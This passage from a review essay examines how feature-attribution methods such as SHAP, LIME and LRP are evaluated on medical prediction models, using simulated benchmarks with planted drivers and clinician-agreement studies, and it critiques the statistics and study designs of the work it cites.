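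| Fouquier and colleagues | 100 people at five time points; 38 drivers and 1,177 other features | Random forest for repeated measurements; BorutaSHAP | The planted drivers | 34 drivers found, with 2 false positives |
| Spadaccini and colleagues | 500 to 3,000 cases; ten features, all correlated at 0.3 | Three Bayesian models; marginal Shapley values | The planted effects | RuleSHAP separated drivers from noise best |

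XAI-Bench compares attributions with the network's own behaviour, so its results don't account for model error. Standard SHAP scored 0.81, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features scored 0.93, LIME scored 0.71 and random attributions scored zero. Part of the gap between the two SHAP versions reflects the choice of target, because standard SHAP estimates marginal values and the benchmark scores methods against conditional ones. In the lactate example, a method that scored the driver and its copy at 0.48 each would get full marks. The 0.81 is therefore not the rate at which SHAP finds the drivers of an outcome.

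XAI-Bench also suggests that tests without ground truth can be misleading. The attribution method breakDown had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the exact Shapley values. Yet it ranked first on monotonicity, which checks whether the sizes of features' effects follow the expected order as the features are added. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.53 for random attributions.

The flight-delay comparison is weaker evidence about drivers than its title suggests. Islam and colleagues calculate their reference scores by multiplying each feature's value by its importance in XGBoost and rescaling the results to add up to a prediction, so the reference is another attribution method rather than a set of drivers planted in the data. Their ranking measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. If each of 42 features is worth one point less than the feature ranked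 above it, a random order still scores about 0.83 on average. On that assumption, SHAP's 0.85 and LIME's 0.84 are both close to chance. In the overall ranking, however, SHAP had the same top five features as the reference, while LIME had only three of them.

Spadaccini and colleagues come closest to isolating the model's errors, because they calculate the Shapley values of their models directly instead of estimating them from sampled coalitions. Their formula for the outcome is

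y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

Noise accounts for about 80% of the variation, which is more realistic for health data than the benchmark's usual version. The true effect of x₄, for example, is 10(x₄ − 0.5), so any systematic departure from that line comes from what the model learned.

RuleSHAP combines a linear regression with yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, such as "x₂ is below 0.7". It also gives each Shapley value a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. In 100 simulated datasets of each size, RuleSHAP identified more of the real drivers as significant, and fewer noise features, than two other Bayesian models did. In smaller samples, however, it missed the U-shaped effect of x₃. Random forests reconstructed the effects poorly even in large samples and gave spurious effects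 to noise features, and their SHAP scores accurately reflected those errors.

### Finding drivers among irrelevant features

The two false positives in *EXPLANA* are less impressive than they look beside the Bank of England results, because the task was easier. Of the 1,177 irrelevant features, 1,000 were random numbers. The program also only had to keep the drivers, not rank them correctly.

Fouquier and colleagues chose features with BorutaSHAP, which shuffles copies of all the features and keeps an original only if its SHAP importance repeatedly exceeds that of the copies. On a smaller table with 25 relevant and 175 irrelevant microbes, this kept 23 relevant microbes and 5 irrelevant ones. An existing program kept all 25 relevant microbes but also 155 irrelevant ones. Fouquier and colleagues did not run the same shuffling test with another importance measure, so the result may be due more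 to the shuffling than to SHAP.

The results were worse when Fouquier and colleagues analysed changes between every pair of time points instead of the original values. With the 1,000 random features included, the program found 36 of 43 drivers but also produced 30 false positives, nearly half of its selections.

Whether a selected feature is correct can depend on how "driver" is defined, as one simulated example shows. The outcome was happiness, and one input was the colour of a pill. Taking a blue pill after a green one lowered happiness, but green pills had no effect of their own. The program still selected "green", with a small positive SHAP score, because people took green pills at later time points, when happiness was rising anyway. Fouquier and colleagues consider this selection appropriate and count no false positives for that table. They are right if a driver only has to be associated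 with the outcome, but the selection would mislead a reader looking for a pill that makes people happier.

Random features are also a useful check on real data. Spadaccini and colleagues added four columns of random numbers to a Dutch health study before using RuleSHAP to predict blood pressure and cholesterol. In the model trained on 10,000 participants, none of the four had a significant effect on either outcome. A hospital could do the same with its own records. This would detect a model that fits noise, but not the error in the lactate example, because a random column isn't a near-copy of any other column.

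### Indirect causes and features that cause nothing

Even with a perfect model and exact SHAP scores, a causal ground truth can give a different answer. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, designed two small simulations to show this, each with 800 cases for training and 200 for testing. In the first, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee:

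risk = 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise

coffee = 2 × smoking + stress + noise

Coffee has no effect on the risk, but it combines the two causes in nearly the same proportions as the risk does. By these formulas, its correlation with the risk is about 0.82, higher than smoking's 0.72. A random forest, the kind of model Ng and colleagues describe using, would naturally split on coffee. In their reported example, KernelSHAP scored coffee at 1.95 and smoking at 3.24. The coffee score may describe the forest accurately and is wrong only if read as a measure of what causes cancer.

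The second simulation has the opposite problem. Diet and sleep affect cardiovascular risk only through body mass index (BMI):

BMI = 0.4 × diet + 0.5 × sleep + noise

risk = 1.5 × BMI + noise

In the formula, longer sleep raises BMI, so it can test the attribution method but shouldn't be read as a medical claim. Sleep adds nothing to the model's prediction when BMI is already an input. If the model has learned the formula, ordinary marginal SHAP therefore gives sleep a score of zero, even though an extra hour of sleep raises the risk by 0.75 through BMI.

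Causal SHAP tries to correct both errors in three steps. It first infers from the data which features influence which. Next, it changes the value function so that setting one feature also shifts the features it influences. Finally, it multiplies each feature's score by that feature's share of the total estimated causal effect and rescales the scores to add up to the usual total.

In this example, a person sleeps two hours more than average and has an average diet, so her BMI is one unit above average. Her predicted risk is 1.5 above average.

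| | Sleep | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marginal SHAP | 0 | 1.5 |
| With the causal value function only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Causal SHAP, after weighting and rescaling | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The causal value function gives sleep some credit because setting sleep alone changes the expected BMI. BMI causes twice as much risk per unit as sleep, so the last step shifts credit back to BMI. All three rows divide the same 1.5 points between a cause and the pathway through which it acts, and none of them is the only right answer.

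Ng and colleagues judge accuracy against reference scores, which they get by running SHAP on a smaller model that contains only the root causes. For smoking, the reference score is 5.22. Causal SHAP gave 5.35, much closer than KernelSHAP's 3.24. Causal SHAP also scored coffee at exactly zero. For sleep, the reference score is 3.64. Causal SHAP gave 2.24 and KernelSHAP 0.32, while Shapley Flow, an older causal method, came closer with 3.93. Causal SHAP should fall somewhat short for sleep, because sleep shares credit with BMI in the full model and the reference model leaves BMI out.

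The error figures in the lung-cancer comparison need correcting. Ng and colleagues label them root mean squared errors, but for five of the six methods they match the sum of the squared errors for smoking and stress, leaving out coffee. Including coffee would increase the new method's (Causal SHAP's) advantage over KernelSHAP.

A more serious concern is that Causal SHAP gives coffee a score of zero by design. It does this for any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on that feature for every prediction. If a hospital's model used coffee, a doctor relying on these scores would wrongly conclude that it didn't.

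The weights can also distort the scores in a simple case. Suppose a model has learned the lung-cancer formula and a person is one unit above average on both smoking and stress. Smoking then contributes 2 to her risk and stress contributes 1.2. By the published formulas, Causal SHAP would score them at about 2.35 and 0.85, because it counts the strength of each cause twice. The lung-cancer example hardly tests this, since the reference score for stress is only 0.25.

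The simulations also suit the method because all the relationships are linear, as Causal SHAP's regressions assume, and no common cause is missing from the data. The procedure recovered the correct causal diagram in both simulations. Hospital records rarely meet these conditions, because they often omit the severity judgements and social circumstances that influence both treatment and outcome.

Ng and colleagues also tested real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where the true causes were unknown. They added features to the model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP's AUROC was 0.859 and KernelSHAP's was 0.855, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 over five runs. For colorectal cancer, both rounded to 0.63. These differences are too small to favour either method, and a feature that improves prediction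 without being a cause, like coffee, would score well on this test anyway.

### SHAP and a relative of LRP on hospital records

Brankovic and colleagues compared SHAP with deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind several LRP rules, on records from two Australian hospitals. They trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a neural network to predict whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. They trained the same three types of model to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They applied SHAP to the XGBoost models and neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition to the neural networks.

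The ward data had an approximate ground truth because the hospital's system recorded which vital sign triggered each alert. For every correctly predicted alert, Brankovic and colleagues checked whether the top-scored feature came from that vital sign. They could not do this for the readmission data, which included no recorded cause.

The recorded trigger differs from a planted driver because the model may have relied on another feature. For example, it might use rapid breathing to predict that a patient's oxygen level will fall two hours later. An attribution that ranks breathing first would be right about the model but would count as a miss, because the recorded trigger is low oxygen. A method could also score many matches by naming the most common trigger every time, so its match rate should be compared with that baseline.

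An administrative feature such as length of stay can't match any trigger. Such a feature came first in 37% of the correct predictions explained by SHAP for XGBoost, 13% of those explained by SHAP for the network, and 2.7% of those explained by deep Taylor decomposition. The last two figures are for the same network, so if the hospital had chosen deep Taylor decomposition instead of SHAP, its doctors would have seen administrative features at the top far less often.

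Brankovic and colleagues also cite Lauritsen and others, who used deep Taylor decomposition to explain a network that predicts acute critical illness. Neither study simulated the outcome, so neither can show whether LRP recovers the drivers in patient records. A direct test could keep real hourly measurements and simulate deaths from, say, the rise in lactate between the sixth and twelfth hours. To pass, LRP on a recurrent network would have to identify both lactate and those hours.

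### What disagreement and agreement can prove

For the ward patients, the methods agreed on the top feature in 84% of cases over five training runs. They agreed on the top two, in either order, in 20%, and on the top three in less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. A clinician shown three reasons for a patient's risk would therefore almost always have seen a different list if another method or training run had been used.

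Even the 84% agreement may be too high. If an administrative feature ranks first in 37% of cases under one method and 2.7% under another, the two methods can agree on the top feature for at most about 66% of patients. The 84% can be correct only if it covers a different set of patients from the other two figures. Brankovic and colleagues also report slightly lower agreement, 82%, when they count different summaries of one vital sign as the same feature, although this looser rule should not reduce agreement.

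SHAP scores for the network and for XGBoost also sometimes differed in sign. In the readmission data, the sign agreed for 97% of the leading features, 75% of the top five and 41% of all features. So a lower-ranked feature that raises the predicted risk in one model often lowers it or has no effect in the other.

Brankovic and colleagues infer from disagreements like these that at least some of the explanations must be incorrect. But the explanations could disagree and all be correct, because XGBoost and the network may use different features, and even for a single network, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition divide different totals among the features.

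Stable attributions can also be wrong. Ridge regression has a single best solution for a given dataset, so its weights for arterial and venous lactate won't change with the random seed, and SHAP will halve the driver's score every time. Retraining on new samples of patients would change the numbers slightly, but the two measurements would still share the credit.

Agreement between methods can likewise mean that they share a target or a flaw, as marginal SHAP and LRP-0 do in the ridge example. In the first training run on the ward data, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition listed the same top five features for the network, in different orders. One of these was the number of vital signs staff recorded, which SHAP also placed in the top five for XGBoost. Nurses probably take more readings from patients they are worried about, so the feature may well help predict an alert, but taking more readings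 does not make a patient deteriorate.

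## How is agreement with clinicians measured?

Ordinary patient records contain no planted drivers to check attributions against, so many researchers ask clinicians to judge the attributions instead. The least demanding check is for researchers to call their own ranking plausible, as Nguyen and Mittal did. More formal studies collect approval ratings, have an expert review a ranked list, measure overlap with expert-drawn regions, or compare the top features with published risk factors. All of these methods test plausibility, which is how well the attributions match what people expect. Only some of the studies also tested faithfulness, usually only in part.

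### Approval ratings

Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, asked nine haematologists and laboratory technologists to judge explanations of blood-cell images. A deep learning classifier sorted the white blood cells into six types. The researchers measured properties that haematologists use, such as each cell's size, roundness and colour and the number of lobes in its nucleus. They trained a random forest to reproduce the classifier's classifications from these measurements, then applied SHAP to the forest, so SHAP explains the classifier only indirectly.

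Each of the nine staff saw 18 images, with the model's prediction and an explanation based on the SHAP scores. For each image, they answered "agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree" or "disagree" to whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. The reported agreement of 96.9% (157 of 162 answers) includes about 30 answers of "somewhat agree".

Cheong and colleagues compare the 96.9% approval rate with a simple majority of 50%. A better comparison would be the approval rate for wrong explanations, which could be well above 50%, but they did not measure it. The staff saw each explanation next to a prediction that was nearly always correct. An explanation that mentions the orange-red colour of an eosinophil repeats the textbook description of that cell, so a haematologist would probably approve it whatever features the model had used. On the one image with clearly lower approval,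 at six out of nine, the staff who objected thought that the cell was of a different type, so they were rating the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

The study partly tests faithfulness by comparing the forest's answers with the classifier's, which matched for 98.9% of cells. But two models can give the same answers using different features. That could easily happen here, because when the researchers removed the five features that experts ranked highest for lymphocytes and retrained the forest, its precision and recall for that cell type were still 0.98. This experiment does not test SHAP either, because the researchers removed features in the experts' order, not SHAP's.

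### One expert and a ranked list

Showing one clinician only the top-ranked features takes less work. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to estimate Shapley values and applies two versions of it to a model that predicts death in hospital from 56 features of emergency patients. A board-certified emergency physician reviewed the top-ranked features and confirmed that they were plausible and consistent with clinical understanding.

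The two versions are meant to estimate the same quantity, but their global top-ten lists share only two features, age and complicated hypertension. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 56 features would share 1.8 on average. One list includes abdominal pain, AIDS, drug abuse and fainting, and the other includes heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Many of the scores may be so close that small errors change the order, but then neither list reliably shows which features most influence the model's output.

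The physician's approval did not reveal this because almost any ten of the 56 features would look sensible to an expert. The features are vital signs, diagnoses and other facts that emergency researchers commonly use because doctors consider them relevant.

On four non-medical datasets, Fan and colleagues compared their new method's estimates with those of KernelSHAP and SAGE, a method that credits features for reducing a model's errors. The average correlations were all above 0.9. This is good evidence that the new method approximates the older ones, but not that any of them identifies what drives an outcome, which Fan and colleagues did not test.

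### Overlap with regions that experts have drawn

For images, researchers can compare the area an attribution method highlights with an area marked by an expert. Ahmed, Neogi and colleagues (2025), in *A triple pronged approach for ulcerative colitis severity classification*, did this for models that classify images of the inside of the colon as showing mild or severe disease. In 31 images, they drew boxes around the regions SHAP identified as important and compared them with boxes around the inflammation experts had annotated.

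The two usual measures of overlap between regions A and B are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

IoU and Dice both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of regions, so the average Dice over a set of images can't be lower than the average IoU. But Ahmed and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.73 and an average Dice of 0.68. At least one of these figures must be wrong, unless they come from different regions or different images. An IoU of 0.73 corresponds to a Dice of about 0.84, and a Dice of 0.68 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.52, so the true overlap could be anywhere from moderate to high.

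Even a correct overlap figure would need a baseline. If the inflamed area fills 60% of the picture, a box around the whole picture has an IoU of 0.6 and a Dice of 0.75 without using the model. Boxes can also overstate the overlap when a heat map is scattered, because a box drawn around a few distant pixels includes everything between them. Ahmed and colleagues describe the overlap as strong agreement but report no test of whether the model relied on the highlighted regions.

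### Matching against lists of known predictors

Some researchers compare attributions with the medical literature instead of with clinicians' judgments. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a foundation model, a large network that other researchers can adapt to many prediction tasks. It was trained on 2.57 million patient records, and they used it to predict hospital stays of at least seven days and transfers to intensive care. As in the blood-cell study, they trained a second model to imitate the first and applied SHAP to the second model.

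*X-FEMR* compiled a list of known predictors for each task, mostly vital signs from an early-warning score and, for length of stay, diagnoses and measures of frailty. It measured agreement as the share of the events identified by SHAP that were on the list. This share was 2,257 of 7,296 events (0.31) for length of stay and 1,985 of 7,305 (0.27) for intensive care. The paper concludes that the explanations "align well with clinical knowledge".

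A share of 0.31 could be good or bad, depending on how often the listed events occur in the records. Nurses measure heart rate, temperature and blood pressure many times during a hospital stay. If 31% of recorded events were on the list, a random selection of events would also score about 0.31. The measure also counts how often an event appears and ignores the size of its SHAP score, so it favours common measurements over rare but decisive ones.

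The imitation did poorly on this study's test of faithfulness. For transfers to intensive care, it had a recall of 0.25, so it missed three out of four patients for whom the foundation model predicted a transfer. An explanation of the imitation is therefore weak evidence of why the foundation model predicts that a patient will need intensive care. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two models as a limitation.

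### Studies that found poor agreement

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan tested SHAP, LIME and RISE. RISE covers random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. Their network correctly classified 96% of 56 test mammograms as benign or malignant. Two radiologists scored the explanations for ten mammograms on a scale from 0 (completely different from expert opinion) to 3 (complete agreement).

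| Method | Average score, first radiologist | Average score, second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Neither radiologist gave any explanation a 3. They noted that the explanations highlighted fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant areas, and left out features such as the shape and margins of a mass. The methods' explanations also differed from one another. When Rafferty and colleagues compared equal numbers of top-ranked pixels from each method, SHAP shared 25% of them with LIME and 22% with RISE.

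Rafferty and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf methods are unsuitable for this use. They assume that the explanations are at fault because the network was so accurate, but they did not test faithfulness. An accurate network can rely on parts of the image that a radiologist would ignore, so the fault could also lie with the network.

Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, used a stricter procedure for heart recordings. Two experts examined 20 ECGs, half of them normal, without seeing the recorded diagnosis or the model's prediction. They marked the parts of the heartbeat that mattered to their own diagnosis. They did the same for CineECG, which shows the path of the heart's electrical impulse in three dimensions. The researchers compared these marks with attributions for a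 network that distinguishes normal from abnormal ECGs with 83% accuracy. For CineECG, they projected these attributions onto the three-dimensional path.

| Method | Dice, standard ECG | Dice, CineECG | Rank correlation, standard ECG | Rank correlation, CineECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.42 | 0.46 | About 0 | About 0 |
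| LIME | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

KernelSHAP has a Dice of 0.42 even though its scores are unrelated to the experts' marks, because Dobiczek and colleagues chose the cut-off between "highlighted" and "not highlighted" that gave the highest Dice. With uninformative scores, the best choice is to highlight nearly everything. If the experts marked 27% of the signal, highlighting all of it gives a Dice of about 0.42. KernelSHAP's values are therefore probably close to the floor, meaning the Dice that uninformative scores would get. Integrated gradients did only 5 points better on the standard ECG and 10 points better on CineECG, and part of CineECG's apparent advantage comes from its higher floor.

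The poor result for KernelSHAP may also be weak evidence about exact SHAP scores. The software ran the model only 100 times per explanation, for an input of 4,800 numbers (12 channels with 400 time points each). With so few runs, estimation error alone could have scrambled the ranking.

The gradient-based attributions showed the problem that the watermark experiments had suggested for ECGs. In an example that Dobiczek and colleagues examined closely, the scores fell where the signal crossed zero and stayed low during the T-wave, a slow, shallow wave after the main spike. The study did not test faithfulness, so we can't tell whether the network ignored the T-wave or the attribution method missed its influence.

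Larger imaging studies have also found poor agreement. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods, including LRP, with regions drawn by radiologists. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark, and all seven methods located disease significantly less well than they did. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions based on a network's late layers, was generally the best of the seven, but the gap between it and the radiologists was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings. The comparison tests whether a saliency map points to the disease, but it can't show whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

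Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested both whether heat maps meet clinical requirements and whether they correctly reflect the model's decisions. They studied brain tumours on MRI, where each patient has several types of scan that show different features of the tumour, so a useful heat map has to highlight the right place on the right scan. They evaluated 16 methods with computed measures and a survey of clinicians, and found that the methods failed both tests.

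### How far clinicians agree among themselves

An attribution can't match every expert if the experts disagree. In the mammogram study, the two radiologists gave the same score in 17 of 30 cases, or 57%. Some of these matches would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching scores, and pₑ is the share expected if each radiologist had given the same mix of scores at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published scores give a pₑ of 0.40, so kappa is about 0.28. For two of the ten mammograms, one radiologist gave SHAP's explanation a 2 and the other gave it a 0.

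Rafferty and colleagues say that RISE did best, but that conclusion depends on the first radiologist's scores. The second radiologist scored SHAP highest and put RISE level with LIME. With only one rater, the study could have reported either ranking as the expert view.

The blood-cell survey has the opposite problem. Two randomly chosen members of staff agreed about 95% of the time on whether to approve an explanation, but because 97% of all answers were positive, they would have agreed 94% of the time by chance. A version of kappa for more than two raters is only about 0.12. Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are the same, so this low value doesn't mean the staff were careless. But the survey contains almost no information about whether haematologists can tell better explanations from worse ones.

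Clinicians also disagree about how ill patients are. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital independently labelled the same patient data. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and applied all the models to patients from another database. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. If consultants from the same hospital differ this much, they may also disagree about which features of a patient matter most.

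Researchers can measure this limit by comparing the experts with one another in the same way that they compare the experts with the attributions, as the human benchmark for chest X-rays does. Dobiczek and colleagues don't report how much their two experts' marks overlapped, so the Dice of 0.56 is hard to judge. The attributions would be almost as close to an expert as another expert is if the experts overlapped with each other at 0.60, but they would be poor if the experts overlapped at 0.90.

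### Answering first, and wrong explanations

The studies also differ in whether the experts gave their own answer before they saw the model's explanation.

| Study | Who judged | Cases | Did they answer before seeing the attribution? | Check on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheong and colleagues | 9 laboratory staff | 18 images | No | Forest compared with the classifier |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 physician | Ranked lists for one dataset | Not reported | None; only compared with other Shapley estimates |
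| Ahmed and colleagues | Experts who annotated the images | 31 images | Yes | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues | Nobody; published predictors | Two prediction tasks | Does not apply | Imitation compared with the foundation model |
| Rafferty and colleagues | 2 radiologists | 10 images | Not reported | None |
| Dobiczek and colleagues | 2 ECG experts | 20 recordings | Yes | None |

It matters whether clinicians list the important features before or after seeing the model's explanation, because it is easier to find reasons for an explanation than to produce the same one unprompted. A doctor who sees "lactate, age, blood pressure" can agree with all three, even if she would have started her own list with kidney function. If she writes her list first, researchers can calculate the rank correlation between her list and the model's.

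For a different part of Cheong and colleagues' study, experts ranked the features of each cell type by importance. The researchers used those rankings to decide which features to remove before retraining the forest. They could also have compared them directly with SHAP's rankings, which would have been a harder test than asking for approval.

None of the six studies in the table reports showing clinicians deliberately wrong explanations as a control. In the blood-cell survey, the researchers could have replaced some explanations with ones from another cell type without telling the staff which ones were false. A 97% approval rate for the real explanations would show that the staff were reading critically if they approved only 20% of the false ones, but it would mean very little if they approved 90% of them.

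The false explanations should not be too easy to spot. Clinicians would easily reject one based on eye colour for a patient in intensive care. A harder test would keep the same well-known risk factors but shuffle their scores, so that a minor contributor ranked first. If clinicians approved the real and shuffled versions equally often, they would be responding to the names of the features rather than their scores.

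The number of cases also limits what these studies can detect. With ten mammograms, a single score of 3 instead of 0 raises a method's average by 0.3, which is more than the difference between SHAP and LIME for the first radiologist. More raters would not solve this, because they would judge the same ten images. A study needs enough raters to measure how much they disagree, and enough patients to include unusual cases, in which the correct explanation may differ from the textbook one.

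### How common are these evaluations?

Many papers that introduce an explanation method don't test it with users. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 such papers from major AI conferences. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested the method with users. These figures cover AI research in general, so the shares in medical journals may differ.

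*Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, similarly found that developers mostly chose techniques for computational reasons and barely considered clinicians or other end users.

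## Can clinicians' agreement show that an attribution is correct?

Clinicians' agreement is evidence that an attribution is correct only if the same clinicians would have rejected an incorrect one. Studies that rely on agreement rarely check this. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* (2026), a study of blood glucose prediction in people with diabetes, practising clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols. The researchers also looked for published evidence behind the model's thresholds, such as a temperature of 36°C. They concluded that the patterns reflect "mechanistic clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations". But a coincidental correlation that fit a protocol would have passed the same review.

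### Four cases

Suppose a model detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and radiologists look at heat maps of its predictions. There are four possibilities:

| What the model uses | What the heat map highlights | Faithful? | Do the radiologists agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patches in the lungs | The patches | Yes | Yes |
| Traces of a portable X-ray machine | The traces | Yes | No |
| Traces of a portable X-ray machine | Cloudy patches in the lungs | No | Yes |
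| Cloudy patches in the lungs | The patient's shoulder | No | No |

The radiologists see only the heat map, so they can't tell whether the model uses the lungs, or uses traces of the machine and has a misleading map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a plausible but unfaithful map the more worrying failure.

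Some real models rely on features that would make a faithful attribution look wrong to a clinician. Aktas and colleagues describe pneumonia and COVID-19 models that relied on signs of portable imaging or of a particular hospital's equipment. For COVID-19 they cite *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). Other models detected a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors had inserted to treat it. If a heat map for such a model highlights the drain, it correctly shows what the model used, so a radiologist who objects to it has found a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

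Clinicians may also object to a real signal that they did not expect. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a network that predicts insulin doses for hospital patients. They found that SHAP and integrated gradients gave high scores to earlier injections of a different type of insulin from the one being predicted, and took this as a conflict with medical knowledge and a reason to improve the attribution method. But a patient who needs a lot of one insulin may well need a lot of another, so the network could have found a real pattern. Permutation importance, calculated on the network itself, also showed that previous insulin doses influenced the predictions, though it doesn't show whether doses of the other types did.

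Agreement with clinicians is a particularly poor test of attributions when researchers want to find something new. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis in emergency department dyspnoea* ranks 1,596 variables for patients with breathlessness, partly to look for predictors not previously assessed in medicine. If clinicians rejected every unfamiliar variable, they would reject any new predictors too. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a study of 112 clinicians and developers, which found that developers looked for new patterns while clinicians relied on established knowledge.

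### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which agreement should change a reader's opinion:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | correct) / P(agree | incorrect)

Suppose half of all attributions are correct and clinicians agree with 97% of those. If they also agree with 20% of the incorrect ones, their agreement raises the probability that an attribution is correct from 50% to 83%. If they agree with 90% of the incorrect ones, it rises only to 52%.

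For lists of risk factors, we can calculate how often the simplest kind of incorrect ranking, a random one, would look right. Suppose a model has 20 features, 15 of which are already accepted risk factors. A random top five contains 5 × 15/20 = 3.75 accepted factors on average. The chance that all five are accepted is the number of ways to choose five from the 15, divided by the number of ways to choose five from all 20:

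C(15, 5) / C(20, 5) = 3,003 / 15,504 ≈ 19%

| Accepted risk factors in a random top five | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 2 or fewer | 7% |

In 63% of random draws, at least four of the five features are known risk factors, so a paper that finds four in its top five has done no better than most random rankings. Even if all five were known risk factors, the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so no ranking can pass this test.

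The test is much harder to pass by chance if clinicians first list the five features they expect to matter most. A random top five would then share 1.25 features with their list on average, and four or more only 0.5% of the time.

### A control ranking

Researchers can also repair the test by showing clinicians a control ranking next to the real one, without revealing which is which. If 20 patients each have one real and one control explanation, clinicians who can't tell them apart will prefer the real one about ten times. They would prefer it 15 or more times in only 2% of such experiments. What a preference for the real explanation means depends on the control:

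| Control | What a preference for the real explanation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Features drawn at random from the model's inputs | The ranking picks out features that clinicians consider important |
| The same features with their scores shuffled | Clinicians are judging the scores as well as the names |
| Features ranked by their correlation with the outcome | The attribution matches clinical opinion better than a simple table made without the model |
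| Scores for a second model, trained to use a planted shortcut | Clinicians can tell a sound model from a faulty one by its attributions |

Random features are the easiest control to beat, and a simple table of correlations might beat them too. The second model is the most useful control for a hospital worried about shortcuts. If clinicians approve both models' scores equally often, their approval gives no assurance about either model. Even if they prefer the sound model's scores, some of those scores could still be wrong, because an attribution method can reveal a large shortcut and still assign the wrong credit to other features.

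### Errors that approval can miss

Clinicians usually think about causes, while a prediction model uses any association that improves its predictions. A doctor might therefore reject the 74-year-old patient's score for norepinephrine even though it describes the model correctly. The doctor might also accept the patient's score for age as a sign that older patients die more often, even though age is a suppressor.

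Reviewers also tend to know what the answer should be. A cardiologist who sees the prediction "heart failure" can find support for it in almost any list of cardiac measurements. Aktas and colleagues warn that when two attribution methods disagree, choosing the one that matches clinical intuition introduces confirmation bias and defeats the purpose of checking the model.

When clinicians approve a list of feature names, they do not check whether the attribution gives the right direction and size for each feature's effect. He and colleagues asked three endocrinologists to judge explanations for 40 cases in more detail. In the first version of the explanations, the experts accepted 89.8% of the items when the feature only had to be relevant to the insulin dose, 63.3% when the direction of its effect also had to be right, and 52.5% when the size had to be right as well.

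A global ranking also doesn't show whether the attributions for individual patients are correct. If the attribution scores for blood pressure are too high for half the patients and too low for the other half, the average may look sensible even though every patient's explanation is wrong.

### Raising agreement without changing the model

He and colleagues then raised the experts' agreement by changing the explanations. They had started with an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features, and estimated the scores with a regression much like KernelSHAP's. To this regression they added medical rules, so that it minimised

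(mismatch with the network's outputs) + Σₖ λₖ × (violation of medical rule k)

A larger λₖ makes the explanation follow rule k more closely. For example, one patient's lunchtime insulin dropped from 6 to 3 units, and his blood glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason for a lower dose. Doctors would expect it to be a reason for a higher dose, and adding the rule made its score positive.

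The endocrinologists didn't know which version they were judging. The share of items they judged to have the right feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. They had also chosen the three most influential features for each prediction, and the share of these that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the insulin network had not changed. If it really did lower the dose for this patient because of that combination, the new explanation hid a dangerous mistake that the original had exposed.

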